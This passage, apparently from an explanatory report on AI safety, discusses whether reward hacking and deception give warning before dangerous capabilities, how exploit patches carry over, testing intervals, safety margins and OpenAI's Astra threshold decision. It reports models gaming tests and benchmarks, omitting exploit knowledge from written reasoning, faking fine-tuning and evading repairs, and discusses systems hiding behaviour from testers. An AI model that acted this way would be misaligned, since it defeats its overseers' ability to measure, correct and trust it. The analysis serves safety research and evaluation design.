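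Danaher objected that on this view no amount of empirical evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky agreed that the short-term effects of a system's behaviour could not, but suggested looking for other evidence, for instance by monitoring the system's reasoning to record its first intention to hide something. Such monitoring can miss things, as in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, where the written reasoning left out some of the information the model had about the exploits.

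The argument depends on how well an untrustworthy system can deceive its testers. Suppose you start with even odds that a system is untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy system would slip up in 5 percent of tests. After 60 tests without a slip, the probability that it is untrustworthy is only about 4 percent. If it would slip up in just 0.1 percent of tests, the probability is still about 49 percent. Behaviour in tests is therefore almost useless as evidence about a system that can already deceive its testers almost perfectly, but quite good evidence about the clumsier systems that come before it. However, testers can study a clumsy deceiver only if it tries to deceive them, and the calculation about concealment suggests that it might not.

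Most exploits do not involve a plan to deceive anyone. In the switching model, for instance, a system avoids an exploit only until the exploit becomes advantageous, and testers can ask the system to try it before then. The claim that good behaviour below a threshold is weak evidence is therefore correct, but developers can do more than observe behaviour.

### Do people notice and understand the signs?

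Yudkowsky expects people to misread some of the most important warning signs. A system that has begun to understand what its operators will object to, and avoids doing it in front of them, will look as if it has learned to behave. Operators will see the same change whether the system is becoming more obedient or better at avoiding detection.

Christiano had assumed that people would already be alarmed by the time very powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid-19 as an example of how even a clear warning may not lead to action. It spread in fairly predictable waves, but rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories.

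Recent cases of cheating give gradualists little reason to expect warning. Claude Opus 4.6's frequent cheating was obvious on one coding benchmark but almost impossible to detect from its scores on another, so whether people noticed it depended on which benchmark they checked. Even a clear rise in cheating can go unmeasured for a while, as when Cursor's audit of three Claude models came out only after the last of them was in use.

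The opposing side claims that nobody tests for a strategy that hasn't been named. This is true of tests that count a particular behaviour, but people can sometimes name a strategy before any system uses it. Steinhardt gives two rules for doing so.

One way to anticipate a new ability is to look for something that current models can't do and that would help them predict their training text. Larger models keep getting better at prediction, so they are likely to acquire it. A second way is to look for a complicated strategy that would beat the simple one if a model could carry it out reliably. Chain-of-thought prompting, which helped only large models, fits this second pattern.

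In *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, drafted before Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in early 2023, Steinhardt used these rules to identify two abilities that might emerge: deceiving human raters and planning over long periods. The essay describes how a model with internet access might get a higher rating by creating fake accounts, having them answer a question on a forum, and citing the answer as an outside source. Steinhardt gave a probability of over 50 percent that both abilities would lead to reward hacking in future models. The program in which o1-preview added noise to an existing model so that it looked fine-tuned is a fair example of the kind of deception Steinhardt foresaw, though the essay did not predict that particular exploit.

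Developers can also catch an exploit without foreseeing it if they measure the true objective separately. Codex's fake compiler, for example, failed every hidden test, which was enough to reveal that something was wrong. This works only if the exploit doesn't inflate the second measure too.

### Do fixes carry over?

Suppose honest work earns a proxy score of 0.7 and a system has three exploits, which earn 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. Removing the best one lowers the system's proxy score by 0.05 but doesn't change the true score, because the system moves on to the next exploit. Honest work becomes the highest-scoring policy only after the developers have removed all three. If a stronger system can then find a fourth exploit that earns 0.85, gaming the proxy will again score higher than honest work.

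Patching loopholes has failed in some experiments and worked in others. Beigi and colleagues' model moved to the remaining loophole when they closed the other two, and the Qwen agent got round its developers' first repair. But blocking a whole class of commands then effectively stopped the Qwen agent, and Thaman's stricter environment prevented most of the cheating across 13 models. Patching works best when it removes something that many exploits rely on, such as access to the answers, instead of blocking one command.

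Making the proxy closer to the true objective is a more fundamental fix, but it may not be permanent. Beigi and colleagues' model almost stopped cheating under complete tests, but it retained the ability and soon cheated again when the flawed tests returned.

None of this tests Soares's larger claim. Soares imagines a team that trains its systems to let certain characters in video games switch them off, to avoid stripping the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the team concludes that alignment is easy. Soares predicts that these behaviors will fail after the sharp left turn and says that good results before it create "a false sense of security".

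Soares acknowledges that this makes the prediction hard to check in time. Soares thinks most of the evidence that could give advance warning is already available, so people who are not persuaded now may stay unpersuaded until it is too late. Soares says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change this view, and that seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might too, but does not say which thresholds. Without knowing the thresholds, sceptics cannot tell how much good behaviour in increasingly capable models should count against the prediction.

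The gradualists' argument has a similar weakness. In *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, the reply to the optimistic commenter is that this argument amounts to expecting no sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet. That is a little unfair, since a fix that has worked across several generations of models is evidence that it will work on the next. But the evidence gets weaker the more the next system differs from earlier ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a system with many new options.

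### Smooth curves without warning, and warning without smooth curves

In the 2023 remark, Schaeffer infers from a smooth curve that people can see a change coming. But the curve might be smooth only on a measure that nobody is using, or that nobody could have defined beforehand, as in grokking. A smooth score can also be hard to forecast, as Schaeffer and colleagues later found with the Brier score.

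The opposite inference, from an abrupt change to no warning, fails too. Examples exist of every combination:

| How the change looked | People had usable warning | People had little or no usable warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual | The decline in answer quality under best-of-n selection, which Gao and colleagues could extrapolate | The internal mechanism behind grokking, which researchers measured only in hindsight |
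| Abrupt | Induction heads, which Howe forecast from an earlier attention head | The first successful attacks on Zero Energy, which came sooner than AISI expected |

In both cases with usable warning, the researchers knew what they were looking for and had already studied the pattern in similar runs. This knowledge helped them more than the shape of the curve did. Evidence of smooth progress is therefore less reassuring when nobody has identified the exploit. People who already understand an exploit have less reason to be alarmed by a sharp threshold.

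### What this means for tests on weaker systems

Partial credit shows progress that a pass-or-fail score hides, but an average over all the steps can still hide the step that matters, as it may have done on The Last Ones. Testers can report each step separately and start some runs just after a known obstacle to see whether a model that gets stuck there could finish the rest. If it could, one improvement may be enough for the model to complete the whole task.

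Rare behaviour takes many samples to detect. If a model uses an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, it takes about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Asking the model directly to use a known exploit takes far fewer attempts.

To catch a warning reliably, a developer has to test checkpoints at intervals shorter than the warning period. In Beigi and colleagues' run, the combined measure of exploit knowledge gave about 40 steps of warning. A developer who tested every 100 steps would have about a 40 percent chance of testing during that period. Testing every 20 steps would give about two readings, enough to see a rise but not to be sure of its speed.

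The best protection against an exploit no one has identified yet is a separate measure of the true objective that is kept out of training. If developers reward a model for passing their hidden tests, those tests become part of the proxy. The measure also has to cover the situations a new strategy would create. Checks on ordinary traffic, for example, would not have revealed the danger of blocking a ramp.

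#### How large should a safety margin be?

A safety margin is the gap between the level of capability at which a developer must act and the level at which the danger begins. It has to cover all the progress that can happen between one test and the next, plus the time it takes to respond. If capability doubles every d months, developers test every t months and a response takes r months, they should act when capability reaches the following fraction of the dangerous level:

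1 / 2^((t + r) / d)

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. Suppose that danger begins at tasks that take an expert 8 hours, that developers test every 3 months, and that they need 2 months to respond. At that rate of progress, they should act once models can complete 3.8-hour tasks, about half the danger threshold. To also allow for a model that arrives seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did on Epoch AI's index, they should act at about 1.4 hours, just over a sixth of the threshold.

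Developers can set a margin like this for a capability that they can measure well below the danger level. If they know of a specific exploit, they can also set one on its success rate. For example, if a model would switch to the exploit at a 70 percent success rate, they might decide to act at 40 percent. For exploits they have not identified, they can only set margins on general skills that many exploits would need, such as attacking software.

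#### OpenAI's decision on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply one of the capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

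On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. It had reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before, based on evaluations over the previous few days and on expert assessments.

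Gradualists can point out that the system worked. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, long before its models came near this level, so it had already named the danger and made a plan. It acted while it was still unsure whether Astra had reached the threshold, which gave it some margin. Before the public release, it also limited Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored its reasoning for risky actions, and paused internal work that did not meet the stricter security rules.

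But the sign appeared in Astra, not in a weaker model. OpenAI had to pause some work already under way, so parts of the company had been using a possibly Critical model without the protection OpenAI then decided it needed. The announcement also gives no numerical safety margin or interval for repeating the tests. A rule to act when a level can't be ruled out provides a margin only if the tests are recent and sensitive enough to raise the doubt in time.

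Testing at fixed intervals would not be enough, because a newer checkpoint, a new tool or permission, or a larger token budget can each make an exploit possible between scheduled tests. In addition to regular testing, developers therefore need to re-test after changes like these, before the changed system starts its ordinary work.
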